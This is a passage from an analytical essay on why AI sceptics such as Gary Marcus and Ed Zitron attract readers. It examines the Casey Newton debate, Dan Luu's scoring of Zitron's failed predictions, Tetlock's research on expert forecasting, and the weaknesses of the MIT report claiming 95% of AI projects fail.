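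Williams thinks the model is too simple because it treats every belief as equally important to the person who holds it and leaves out how demand changes when a belief comes under attack.

### Newton's case against the sceptics

In December 2024 several well-known technology writers argued over whether AI's critics were supplying this kind of justification, though they didn't use Williams's terms. Casey Newton started the argument with the Platformer essay that sorted critics into a "fake and sucks" camp and a "real and dangerous" one. At a recent conference in Berkeley, he had noticed that critics who work on AI or study it feared its power. Outside critics, who post on social networks and write newsletters, mostly dismissed it.

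Newton gave three kinds of evidence that AI was real. First, ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. Second, technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year, which he took as a sign that they had seen something real, though he admitted they could be wrong. Third, he listed things AI had done in 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice and helping an Australian bank halve its customers' losses from scams.

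He then set out the opposing argument, which holds that language models predict text without understanding it and that making them larger brings smaller and smaller gains. According to this argument, these limits are permanent, so the industry will probably never recover its investment.

Newton associated this view with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Marcus had published tasks that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed, and by 2023 GPT-4 could do all of them. Newton borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of a cycle in which critics name a task they say needs true intelligence, a new model does it, and the critics name a harder one. Marcus told Newton that companies often train models on the exact examples he publishes, and that the models still fail on slight variations.

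Newton granted that Marcus doesn't quite say AI is fake, but complained that Marcus's arguments help people who do by giving them "academic credentials and a sheen of empirical rigor". He argued that those people then take comfort in expecting AI to disappear and don't prepare for the harm it could do. As an example of that harm, he cited Amazon's chief security officer, who said the company went from seeing about 100 million attempted cyberattacks a day to 750 million within six or seven months.

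Erik Hoel had made a similar argument two years earlier in *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He thought Marcus and other critics had kept everyone from taking AI's progress seriously sooner by judging AI on how closely it resembled a human mind.

Newton's remark about credentials closely fits the rationalization constraint, because a professor's arguments can make the hope that AI is a fraud look respectable. But Newton offered no evidence about readers, such as a survey or even one example of someone who stopped worrying about AI after reading Marcus.

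### The sceptics reply

In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus answered that the two camps were a false choice and that he belonged to neither. He uses speech recognition and satellite navigation almost every day. He expects AI with human-level general abilities eventually, though not soon and not from language models alone, and he wants a global treaty in place before it arrives. He called the passage about credentials disgraceful and compared it to holding Taylor Swift responsible for any murderers who enjoy her music.

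He also argued that a stupid AI can be dangerous. People can use one to produce propaganda, and an army might let a system that makes things up choose its targets.

David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, developed this point in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He distinguished between technology that works as intended but has bad effects when many people use it, and technology that institutions adopt even though it doesn't work well. ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that locates gunfire for the police, illustrates the difference. Early coverage was about whether such surveillance was acceptable. In 2024 an audit found that the system was wasting New York officers' time, a problem that anyone worried only about its power would have missed.

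Karpf also conceded to Newton that anyone searching his posts would surely find some version of "AI is fake and it sucks", written as a joke about a powerful man's product. So the crude version does circulate, even among critics whose longer work is more careful.

Technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr. wrote in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024) that Newton had counted users and product launches while ignoring the companies' finances and the harm their products do. Paris Marx, who writes Disconnect, accused Newton of confirmation bias. Newton keeps a file of stories about what AI can do, and Marx found that the ones Newton listed were overwhelmingly positive and that many were misdescribed.

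Marcus also denied that being a sceptic is fun. He said that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and other leading figures had ridiculed him, and that their followers then sent him hate mail. Marx pointed to the damage to critics' careers. This harm is real, but it can also bring rewards. Williams suggests that a belief can prove loyalty to one group precisely because it damages a person's reputation with another. Musk's ridicule may well have helped Marcus with readers who strongly dislike Musk.

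The critics also said that optimism has far more money behind it. Karpf calls technology executives' forecasts "load-bearing predictions" because their purpose is to attract investment. He says that Altman promised AI would solve all of physics while hoping to raise seven trillion dollars, and that Altman wouldn't have to return the money if it didn't. Karpf therefore judges wrong forecasts more harshly when the people behind them have more power. Marx pointed to well-funded public relations teams and to reporters who are too close to the companies they cover. Neither said how much companies spend on publicity, but no newsletter writer has anything like an AI company's resources. This is a good answer to the claim that sceptics have the easier side of the argument, though their readers may still be looking for comfort.

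### Who turned out to be right?

Newton was right that AI would soon do much more than it could in 2024. He had expected people to pay $200 a month for help with code, mathematics and science. By the summer of 2026, AI agents could build a regex engine, which searches text for patterns, with only minutes of human work. Luu estimates that the whole project, including speeding up an existing search tool, would once have cost over a million dollars. That summer OpenAI's Astra model also solved open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to the podcast summaries in StationLM's *Gary Marcus*, Marcus objected that such gains apply only to problems whose solutions can be formally verified. His objection fits the cycle Newton described, although a critic who narrows a claim may still be right.

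Marcus misjudged the pace of AI progress. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he argued that progress had already slowed, citing Google's Gemini 2, which scored 35.1 on a benchmark where the previous version had scored 34.3. He had often speculated that the slowdown might last five years, but within two years AI was producing new mathematics.

Marcus's narrower claim was that more data and computing power alone would not produce general intelligence. This is harder to assess, because companies added other methods while they scaled up their models. Karpf judged in 2024 that Marcus had been right, when OpenAI seemed to be turning from larger models to o1, which works through problems step by step. In 2026 Marcus called Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, "the single biggest advance in AI since the LLM", according to YesPress' *Gary Marcus*. He credited its symbolic component, which follows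 explicit rules, and saw the advance as support for the hybrid systems he had long recommended. He may be right about what language models lacked but have underestimated how quickly companies would add it.

The sceptics' complaint about the two camps has held up better. Marcus warned in 2022 that chatbots would contribute to deaths such as suicides, and he says the first cases occurred in 2023. A chatbot can harm a vulnerable person without being very intelligent, and that remains true as models improve.

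Ongweso's question about whether AI companies can make money remains open. In November 2026, Marcus wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the bubble "may finally have popped", after what he described as a $2.5 trillion fall in the markets, but we can't tell from one bad day for shares whether the companies will eventually repay their investors.

Marcus's overall record may be better than his forecast about the pace of progress. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter posts between 2022 and 2026 and found more of them right than wrong. But a simple count gives a remark about one product's flaws the same weight as a forecast for the whole field.

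### What critics earn

Zitron's newsletter led to most of his other media work. The end-of-year post *thank you*, from Where's Your Ed At, says that Cool Zone Media recruited him to make a podcast as a direct result of the newsletter. *The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025), citing a Wired profile, reports that the podcast had entered Spotify's top 20 technology shows by late 2025. That year Zitron recorded more than 110 episodes, gave at least 50 interviews and worked on a book due in 2027.

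He also began selling a premium newsletter for $7 a month or $70 a year. He doesn't say in his retrospective how many people pay. If 1% of his 88,500 subscribers paid the annual price, he would receive about $62,000 a year before fees, and at 5%, about $310,000. He also earns money from the industry he attacks. According to Longreads, he is still a publicist for mostly technology clients, including some AI companies.

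Marcus has a larger newsletter. Every issue is free, but Reletter's *Marcus on AI* lists thousands of paid subscribers, who presumably pay mainly to support him. This is close to the exchange Williams describes, in which readers give a writer admiration as well as money in return. Marcus has also written six books, and Fortune's *Gary Marcus* lists articles by him from 2025 and 2026.

Writers who don't attack AI can do at least as well. In *200,000 Subscribers*, Sebastian Raschka thanks the readers of his long technical articles about language models. Subscriptions to Wired, a magazine that covers technology companies critically, rose by more than 200,000 in a year, according to CJR's *No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026). Wired covers much more than AI, so its growth shows only that critical reporting on the technology industry can sell.

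| Writer or outlet | Main approach | Latest audience figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Criticises language models and calls for regulation | More than 123,000 newsletter subscribers, up from 103,000 in 2025 |
| Ed Zitron | Attacks AI as a bad business | About 88,500 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2025, up from about 47,000 a year earlier |
| Sebastian Raschka | Explains how language models work | 200,000 subscribers in 2026 |
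| Wired | Investigates technology companies | More than 200,000 new subscribers in a year, reported in March 2026 |

Raschka has more than twice as many newsletter subscribers as Zitron had at the end of 2025, so a writer doesn't need to be angry about AI to attract a large audience. The figures include non-paying subscribers and some people who no longer open the emails.

Hostility to AI isn't enough to attract readers either. Ongweso's reply to Newton was at least as harsh as Marcus's, but an item he posted the same month on his newsletter, The Tech Bubble, had 20 likes in a saved copy of the page. Marcus's posts from early November 2026 had between 153 and 445. Likes are a crude measure, and the counts are nearly two years apart. But Williams would expect such a gap, because readers who can't judge an argument in advance go to writers they have already heard of.

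### Audience capture

Audience capture happens when a commentator's views shift towards what the audience rewards. Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes, describes how it might happen to a critic. A provocative opinion brings attention and likes, so the critic states it more strongly the next time. Eventually the opinion becomes part of the critic's identity and "personal brand", and they can no longer change it.

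Rewards have influenced what Zitron publishes. He says that *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, from 2025, raised his profile "in a way that I never expected". By the end of that year he had written a second volume and a *Hater's Guide* to the chip maker Nvidia for paying subscribers. He repeated a format that worked, but this doesn't show that he changed his mind to please people.

Zitron seems to have held his opinions before he had most of his audience. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, he denies writing for clicks or betting against AI shares, and says he has attacked technology fads since 2021, including the audio network Clubhouse and digital collectibles (NFTs). Marcus dates his public criticism of neural networks to 1992, when few people outside the field cared. Readers who wanted such opinions may have found writers who already held them. A rationalization market can work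 this way without changing any writer's mind, because many people publish opinions and readers make a few of them famous.

An audience may also keep a critic's views from changing. Luu found Reddit users reporting that Zitron's forum bans people who post evidence that AI is improving. If they are right, his supporters' forum excludes the people most likely to correct his mistakes. In his retrospective, Zitron invites readers to that forum and tells them they are far from alone. A critic who changes his mind after building such a community risks losing friends as well as income.

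Competition between critics may affect their tone more than their opinions. Willison quotes Anil Dash's complaint about scathing critics, and Dash adds that their contest has done nothing to slow the adoption of AI. But critics have a reason to keep writing scathing posts if those posts bring them followers.

Researchers looking for audience capture would have to compare what a critic wrote before and after a sudden gain in readers. They would also need similar critics whose audiences didn't grow, since everyone's views on AI may have hardened over the same period. Marcus's praise for Claude Code suggests that a critic with a large sceptical following can still admire an AI product, though he presented the tool as proof that he had been right.

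### Does it matter why an argument is welcome?

Rejecting a claim because of its source or who likes it, without looking at the evidence, is the genetic fallacy. Marcus makes this objection in his joke about Taylor Swift. Even if all his readers wanted AI to fail, that would not be evidence about whether language models can reason. Newton did give separate evidence that AI was improving, and only that evidence can support his case against Marcus.

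The same goes for personal interests. In a later Platformer column, *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I*, Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Zitron has clients in AI. These connections give readers reason to check both men's facts, but they don't make the facts wrong.

The market account can still help readers judge how much a critic's popularity should count as evidence. Suppose a reader is 50% sure that an article predicting an AI crash is right, then learns that it has become hugely popular. If the public rewards accuracy, a correct article might have a 60% chance of becoming that popular and a mistaken one a 10% chance. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now be 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%, sure that the article is right. If people share such articles because they want AI to fail, a mistaken one might have a 50% chance, while a correct one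 still has a 60% chance. The reader should then be only 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%, sure, though the article's popularity is still slight evidence in its favor.

Williams goes further and argues that beliefs sustained in this way are likely to be inaccurate, because the market selects writers for traits more typical of lawyers than of truth-seekers. Readers who know about AI companies' finances only from one popular critic therefore have good reason to be cautious. The argument applies much less to someone who has read the companies' accounts and reached the same conclusion as the critic.

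Researchers could also test this account against subscription data. If people read sceptical newsletters to protect a belief, subscriptions should rise when a new model impresses the public, because that threatens the belief. If they read to find out what will happen, subscriptions should rise when AI companies disappoint and fall when they succeed. Any big story about AI may bring in new readers, so researchers would have to compare the sceptics' daily figures with those of a technical newsletter such as Raschka's.

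## Do readers leave a critic whose predictions fail?

A critic whose forecasts fail should lose some of the readers who want to know what will happen, but the failures should matter much less to people who read mainly for arguments they like. Ed Zitron is a useful case because he has made specific forecasts about AI, some with numbers and dates. Dan Luu checked them in 2026 and found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything". Yet Zitron's newsletter had almost doubled its subscribers during 2025, while some of those forecasts were failing.

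### How Luu chose and scored the predictions

Luu decided to review Zitron's predictions after seeing a list of failed ones on r/accelerate, a Reddit community of AI enthusiasts. Luu didn't think the list's author had picked especially bad predictions, but couldn't tell whether the selection was unbiased, so Luu made a separate list. Luu had read whole books for an earlier review of well-known futurists, but Zitron wrote more than 440,000 words in 2025 alone and, in Luu's view, repeats himself too much to read in full. Luu therefore asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the linked posts and dropped items where ChatGPT seemed to have misread Zitron.

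Luu also dropped predictions that couldn't be proved wrong or were almost bound to come true. For example, Zitron wrote that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit user counted this as a failure because OpenAI hadn't collapsed. Luu pointed out that the prediction was correct, since OpenAI had raised the money, but left it out because any company that spends more than it earns must find money or close.

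Under the Brier score, a standard way of scoring forecasts, safe predictions do little to offset a confident mistake. The score is the squared difference between the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 99.9% chance scores 0.000001 if it happens and 0.998 if it doesn't, and it would take hundreds of safe predictions to dilute one such mistake in the average. But Zitron doesn't state probabilities. Luu infers near-certainty from his language, and a writer who says an executive should be fired over a forecast may only be exaggerating.

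Luu's method can't reliably show what percentage of predictions were right. Nobody knows how ChatGPT picked the list of predictions, which may include too many that people had already mocked. Luu scored the list alone, and says a careful review would need a team rating the predictions independently. Luu also expects the essay to contain several errors. After publication, a reader noticed that one forecast Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. But these weaknesses matter less for individual predictions that anyone can check against public data.

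### Three predictions that failed

In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. He thought they were forcing AI into their products out of desperation. Luu compared this with the companies' accounts:

| Company | Revenue in 2025 (growth) | Operating profit in 2025 (growth) | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 | Profit growth, first half of 2026 |
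|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $201 billion (22%) | $83 billion (20%) | 30% | 10% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $403 billion (15%) | $129 billion (15%) | 23% | 30% |
| Microsoft | $305 billion (17%) | $143 billion (21%) | 18% | 19% |

For Meta, Zitron had relied on an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing monthly users, but most other estimates showed the number rising. Even if Facebook had been losing users, that would not have shown that Meta was in financial trouble, since its revenue and profit were growing quickly.

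Some of Microsoft's growth comes from AI companies renting its computers. In *AI’s Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Zitron discusses documents he obtained on OpenAI's spending and says the company spent about $8.6 billion running its models on Microsoft's cloud in the first nine months of 2025. Microsoft's revenue rose by $43 billion that year, so this spending can explain only part of the increase.

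The second prediction was about Google's forecast that its chatbot, Gemini, would have 500 million users by the end of 2025. Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, should lose his job over it. Gemini had 350 million monthly users in March 2025, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Has 350 Million Monthly Users, Reveals Court Hearing*, so it needed to grow 43% in nine months. It passed 650 million by November (Fortune, 2025), and Luu says it had 750 million by the end of the year. By May 2026 it had 900 million (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

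These figures don't show that Gemini makes money, since a monthly user may pay nothing and open it only once. But Zitron's forecast was about the number of users. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with his claim that Google was pushing AI into everything. Dennis Snell, whom Luu quotes, pointed out that a company willing to do that could raise Gemini's user count as high as it liked.

Zitron's third and most important prediction was that language models would stop improving. He wrote in the summer of 2024 that they could do little more than they already did, and that December he wrote that AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year. He told Bateman in November 2025 that models "aren't getting better", and in January 2026 he said they were basically the same as a year before. Luu notes that these statements imply almost no progress since December 2023, though in mid-2026 Zitron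 admitted there had been limited improvement. He also concedes in IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more* that models might be better at coding.

He expected the halt because companies were running out of good text to train on, and because he believed that models would go on making things up as often as they did in 2024. Luu had already seen ways around both problems. A program can run the code a model writes, test it and make the model try again until the tests pass. Companies can also produce new training data by giving models tasks whose answers software can check.

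By April 2026, models as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what GPT-4 had cost at its release, according to The Argument. About 30% of the 500 largest American companies had contracts with a leading AI start-up. AI has since solved mathematical problems that were open for decades. Zitron distrusts benchmarks because companies can train models to pass them, and Luu has doubts about benchmarks too. But whether a mathematical proof is correct doesn't depend on the model's benchmark scores.

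### Are his financial claims any better?

An AI product can be useful and still lose money, so Zitron could be wrong about the technology and right about the business. He is right that OpenAI loses enormous sums. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Zitron had told Bateman to watch whether costs rose along with revenue. OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled in a year, but its costs rose enough that its loss grew too.

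He also says that no AI company makes a profit even on inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. If so, every new customer could add to the losses. The Argument's writer cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that OpenAI earned more from GPT-5 than it spent running it, but replaced the model before earning back the cost of developing it. If that is right, OpenAI could cut its losses by releasing new models less often, though it might lose customers to its rivals. The quarterly loss includes both running and development costs, so it doesn't show who is right.

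Zitron's revenue estimates have held up less well. Where's Your Ed At lists among his 2025 achievements a report that OpenAI's revenue for the year was about $4.5 billion by the end of September. Other outlets had reported $4.3 billion for the first half alone. If $10 billion was almost three times the revenue of the same quarter a year earlier, OpenAI took in roughly $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, bringing the nine-month total to almost $8 billion. Zitron calculated his figure from OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, assuming they were 20% of revenue, and told Bateman it was a minimum. It would be too low if OpenAI had sales that didn't count toward those payments.

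He also made simpler mistakes with Anthropic. In a spreadsheet, Zitron estimated the company's 2025 revenue at $3.6 billion, and he suggested that something was wrong with its figures. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Luu quotes, checked the spreadsheet and found that Zitron had left out some days in February, counted ten days in March twice and treated two months as one. Once these errors were corrected, Anthropic's numbers added up.

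His distrust of the companies' headline figures was partly justified. In April 2026 he said that OpenAI probably counted free usage as revenue, though he admitted he had no proof. In September many outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $70 billion. Axios then reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that this figure was too high because it counted sales through partners in full. The excess did not come from free usage, and the corrected figure of about $50 billion was still twice the rate OpenAI had announced in March. But growth may have slowed since. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), the figure barely changed during October and November, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

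Zitron's forecasts of when the business would fail were wrong. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces two of them from Luu's list. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, Zitron answered "No later than Q2 2026", but that quarter passed without a collapse. He also said that the coding company Cursor was dying and that a price of even $10 billion was implausible. It sold in 2026 for $60 billion. Belief in a bubble does not excuse the low estimate, because expecting buyers to overpay is a reason to predict a high price.

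Zitron's predictions have also become harder for readers to check. Luu found mistaken forecasts up to November 2025, but most of Zitron's later predictions either had no clear test or hadn't yet come due. Around that time, Zitron wrote that attaching dates to predictions wasn't very useful. Luu suspects he was reacting to his failed forecasts, but leaving out dates may also be good judgement, since investors who correctly see that prices are too high often can't tell when they will fall.

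### How supporters defend him

Luu read every major discussion of Zitron on two programmers' forums, Hacker News and Lobsters, and several elsewhere. People in them cited Zitron as someone who had looked at the numbers.

When critics pointed out Zitron's errors, his supporters most often replied that people attack his style because they can't answer his arguments. Luu usually found that someone in the same thread had already answered those arguments. Other supporters said that a critic had refuted only some of Zitron's points, or denied that Zitron had made the failed prediction. Some replied that AI's promoters had been wrong too, which is often true but doesn't make Zitron right. A few people who wrote to Luu after the essay appeared said, falsely, that Luu worked at Nvidia.

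Another defence is that Zitron is early rather than wrong. This makes sense for a financial crash, which could still happen, but not for the claim that models would not improve between 2024 and 2026, because they already have. Some supporters deny the improvement instead. In a Hacker News exchange, simianwords quoted Zitron's 2024 remark that waiting a year wouldn't truly fix AI video. Another user replied that benchmarks show AI improving steadily rather than exponentially, and concluded, "So his prediction was correct." That user was treating a forecast of almost no progress as a forecast of steady progress.

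These are the signs one would expect if supporters judged Zitron more leniently than his opponents. But they come from one writer, Luu, who read forum threads without counting the defences or drawing a sample, and who was already convinced that Zitron was wrong. People who post in threads about Zitron are also likely to care more about him than ordinary subscribers do. Most importantly, readers who lose faith in a writer may cancel their subscriptions without saying anything, so a forum full of loyal supporters would look much the same whether 1% or 40% of the audience had left.

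Some supporters value claims that haven't failed. Tsai quotes a Hacker News user who thinks Zitron is right on three points: OpenAI and Anthropic probably can't earn enough to meet their commitments, managers push AI on staff without understanding it, and too many data centres could cause an economic crisis. All three could be true even if models keep improving. The user could accept every failed prediction on Luu's list and still have a reason to subscribe.

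Readers may also forget the failed predictions. Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, argues that what Zitron writes differs vastly from what people remember of it. Financial experts have also worried about how much companies spend on AI, so someone who remembers only that Zitron warned about spending will think his record is good. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, Heer complains that the press keeps choosing Zitron as its AI sceptic when more accurate ones are available.

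The length of Zitron's work makes its mistakes harder to find. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), he advertises his paid newsletter as a weekly that usually runs to between 10,000 and 18,000 words an issue. Luu needed more than 1,000 words to answer a small part of one talk, and estimates that refuting its first 90 seconds would take at least half an hour, even with all the facts to hand. Few subscribers would do that much checking, and most have no reason to read the people who do.

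### Zitron's own account

Zitron says he became interested in AI finance in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and the staff's loyalty to Altman struck him as cult-like. He looked for profits that would justify the excitement and found mostly losses. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, he says financial waste and environmental destruction alarm him, but that this doesn't cloud his judgement.

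He has a list of successes as well. In March 2025 he published a long attack on CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, before most people had paid it much attention. That September he argued that OpenAI could not afford its $300 billion deal with the software company Oracle. He also says he raised doubts about Nvidia several weeks before the investor Michael Burry did. He deserves some credit for raising these questions early, and other journalists later took up several of these subjects, but being early doesn't show that his answers were right.

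Zitron's replies about past errors have been brief. Pixel Envy reports that when Vanity Fair asked about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in two years. He told Bateman that he had never said the largest technology companies would collapse. He had, however, called Meta a dying company. His denial may be literally true, since a dying company can survive for decades, but it doesn't tell listeners about that earlier claim. In *Premium* in November 2026, Zitron (2026) complained that people who identify a bubble early are told that being early is the same as being wrong. The two are nearly the same for an investor who sells too soon, but the exact date of a crash matters less to a town deciding whether to approve a data centre.

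Bateman also asked Zitron what evidence would change his mind. Zitron first said he didn't know, then suggested a way to run language models for a tiny fraction of a cent per query, though he doubted this would happen. When the radio programme On the Media asked how he could be so certain of a collapse, he answered "I feel it in my soul", according to a Wired profile quoted by Longreads. Readers who share that feeling might find the answer honest, even if it might alarm anyone who wants forecasts from him.

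Zitron explains both his appeal and his unpopularity in a Reddit comment that Luu reproduces. He says that he writes with open emotion and that some men dislike this because they repress their own feelings. He describes himself as an outsider who never earned his place at a large newspaper or a bank, and says that he works harder than others and that his thoroughness makes less careful writers look bad. In his review of 2025, he tells readers that people who are afraid or outraged far outnumber executives and AI promoters. Luu thinks Zitron is very good at telling his audience what it wants to hear, and takes the Reddit comment as a clue to what that is.

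Molloy (2025), a sympathetic writer, argues instead that people read Zitron because he says things about AI that technology journalists won't. Fame is unlikely to have drawn Zitron's first 300 or so readers. By late 2025, however, Bateman introduced him by noting that mainstream economists and even AI executives were discussing a bubble. Some of that year's new subscribers may have come because the subject was in the news.

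### Tetlock's study of experts

Zitron's predictions are unusually confident, but confident experts with poor records were common long before AI. From the mid-1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, including academics, officials and journalists. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked the experts questions such as whether a government would fall or a country's debt would grow. Most questions had three possible outcomes, which were staying about the same, going up or going down. The experts gave a probability for each outcome, producing about 82,000 estimates in total.

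Tetlock's design avoids the main weaknesses of Luu's. He set the questions before anyone knew the answers, so he couldn't choose the worst forecasts afterwards. The experts gave numerical probabilities, so he didn't have to guess how sure they were. He could also compare their forecasts with simple rules. As a group, the experts did only slightly better than a rule that gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than one that assumed recent trends would continue.

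The experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their politics or qualifications did. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts who explain events with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily "foxes". Foxes were more accurate, but hedgehogs were more confident and appealed more to the media. Experts in high media demand were also more overconfident than little-known ones. An editor who wants a clear quotation has a reason to call a hedgehog, and usually nobody checks the forecast later.

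Tetlock also went back to experts whose forecasts had failed. Many kept their original theory and explained the failure away, often by saying they had been right about everything but the timing. Zitron's supporters make the same excuse for him. Forecasters can go on defending a failed prediction for decades. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. India's population later doubled, and its people ate more on average. Ehrlich said in 2015 that he would now use even more apocalyptic language, and he was still a public figure when he died in 2026. Luu sees the same habit in Ray Kurzweil, who made optimistic forecasts about technology.

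Tetlock's finding about fame is a correlation. Producers may choose overconfident people, success may make people overconfident, which resembles audience capture, or both may be true. The study also predates newsletters and covers experts and the journalists who called them. Tetlock measured how much attention experts got and how accurate they were, but did not track whether audiences left after a mistake.

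### Why readers stay

Together, the case and the study suggest that a commentator can gain a large audience without forecasting well, and that failed forecasts don't reliably end a career. They don't show that accuracy has no effect. Zitron might have grown faster with a better record, and his subscriber total could rise even if some readers left. His last published count is from the end of 2025, before the bubble failed to burst by the middle of 2026 as he had predicted, so it can't show how subscribers reacted.

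The growth in Zitron's subscribers also doesn't show that people subscribed to protect a belief. They may not know that his forecasts failed, or they may know and subscribe for his reporting on company finances. A survey of subscribers could separate these possibilities. Researchers would ask them what Zitron had predicted about Gemini, model progress and the date of the crash, and what happened. They would then show a random half the correct figures and compare how many in each half had cancelled a few months later. If the correction didn't change the cancellation rate even among people who had wrongly believed the forecasts came true, accuracy would not be what keeps them subscribed.

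## How does the prevailing mood decide which critique is heard?

In the summer of 2025, many people saw headlines claiming that 95% of companies' AI projects fail. The researchers behind the claim were themselves promoting a kind of AI. The claim may have spread because it suited the prevailing mood, meaning whether most public talk about AI leans hopeful or hostile at a given time. If so, good timing could make a weak study better known than a strong one.

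### Where the 95% figure came from

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (July 2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that companies had put $30 billion to $40 billion into generative AI and that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return". They worked with Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that develops ways for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to find and work with one another. They based their findings, which they called preliminary, on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

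They don't fully explain how they reached 95%. The nearest thing to a calculation is a chart showing how many organisations got to each stage with two kinds of AI:

| Kind of tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Successfully implemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% counts every organisation that did not succeed with a specialised tool, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. It also excludes general chatbots, which 40% of organisations had successfully implemented. Challapally and colleagues discount these because they think chatbots help individual workers without doing much for profits. They may be right, but helping individual workers is still much more than zero return.

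They also define success differently. Beside the chart, success means that users or executives have remarked on a specialised tool's "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it means that a company used the tool beyond the pilot stage and had measurable targets for it, with returns measured six months after the pilot. In the summary, the 5% are only the tools that "reached production", or regular use. A company could use a tool every day without anyone noticing a marked effect on profits, so the tool could meet one definition but not another.

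Challapally and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems, including that organisations may have defined success differently, that six months may be too short to judge a complex system, and that the chart relies on what individuals told them, not on company accounts. Their report also shows signs of haste. Its table of industries has eight rows, but the text sometimes refers to nine. They estimated the share of AI budgets spent on sales and marketing by asking executives to divide an imaginary $100, and they give the result as about 50% in some places and 70% in another.

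### How much can two or three companies show?

Robert Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, went through the report in February 2026. He thinks the 5% probably comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organisations (Wiblin, 2026).

With so few successes, the data are compatible with very different success rates. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated by the exact binomial method. The top of each interval is the highest true rate at which a random sample would have at least a 1 in 40 chance of containing that number of successes or fewer. The bottom is the lowest true rate at which it would have at least a 1 in 40 chance of containing that number or more.

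| Successes | Rate in the sample | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 52 organisations | 4% | 0.5% to 13% |
| 3 of 52 organisations | 6% | 1% to 16% |
| 2 of 10 organisations that ran a pilot | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 organisations that ran a pilot | 30% | 7% to 65% |

The lower two rows concern Wiblin's main correction. If 20% of organisations piloted a specialised tool and 5% succeeded, then a quarter of those that tried one succeeded, five times the headline rate. The arithmetic is right, but 20% of 52 is only about ten organisations, so Wiblin's figure is even less certain than the 5% it replaces. Wiblin accepts that the study is too weak to be much evidence about AI.

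The real uncertainty is larger than these ranges because the organisations were not a random sample. They had agreed to discuss their AI projects with researchers, and companies with something to boast or complain about may have been more willing to do so.

Wiblin also makes some small mistakes. He says that a quarter of specialised projects rapidly turned a profit, but a project could also count as a success by raising productivity. According to the podcast's written summary, over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies used chatbots regularly. Challapally and colleagues wrote that workers at over 90% of the companies did so, which could mean one or two people at each, although the same mistake appears in a label on one of their own charts.

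### From a newsletter to the stock market

Fortune brought the figure to a wide audience on 18 August 2025, in its newsletter for finance chiefs. Estrada (2025) stated in the headline of *MIT report* that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies "are failing", although the figure was a share of all organisations. The error began with Challapally and colleagues, who had written of a 95% failure rate for companies' AI tools.

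Estrada described a much larger study than the one in the report:

| | Interviews | Survey replies | Public AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | 52 organisations | 153 leaders | More than 300 |
| Estrada | 150 leaders | 350 employees | 300 |

Someone may have mistaken the 153 survey replies for interviews, but that would not explain the 350 employees. Estrada had interviewed Challapally, the lead author, so the numbers could have come from him or from an earlier draft.

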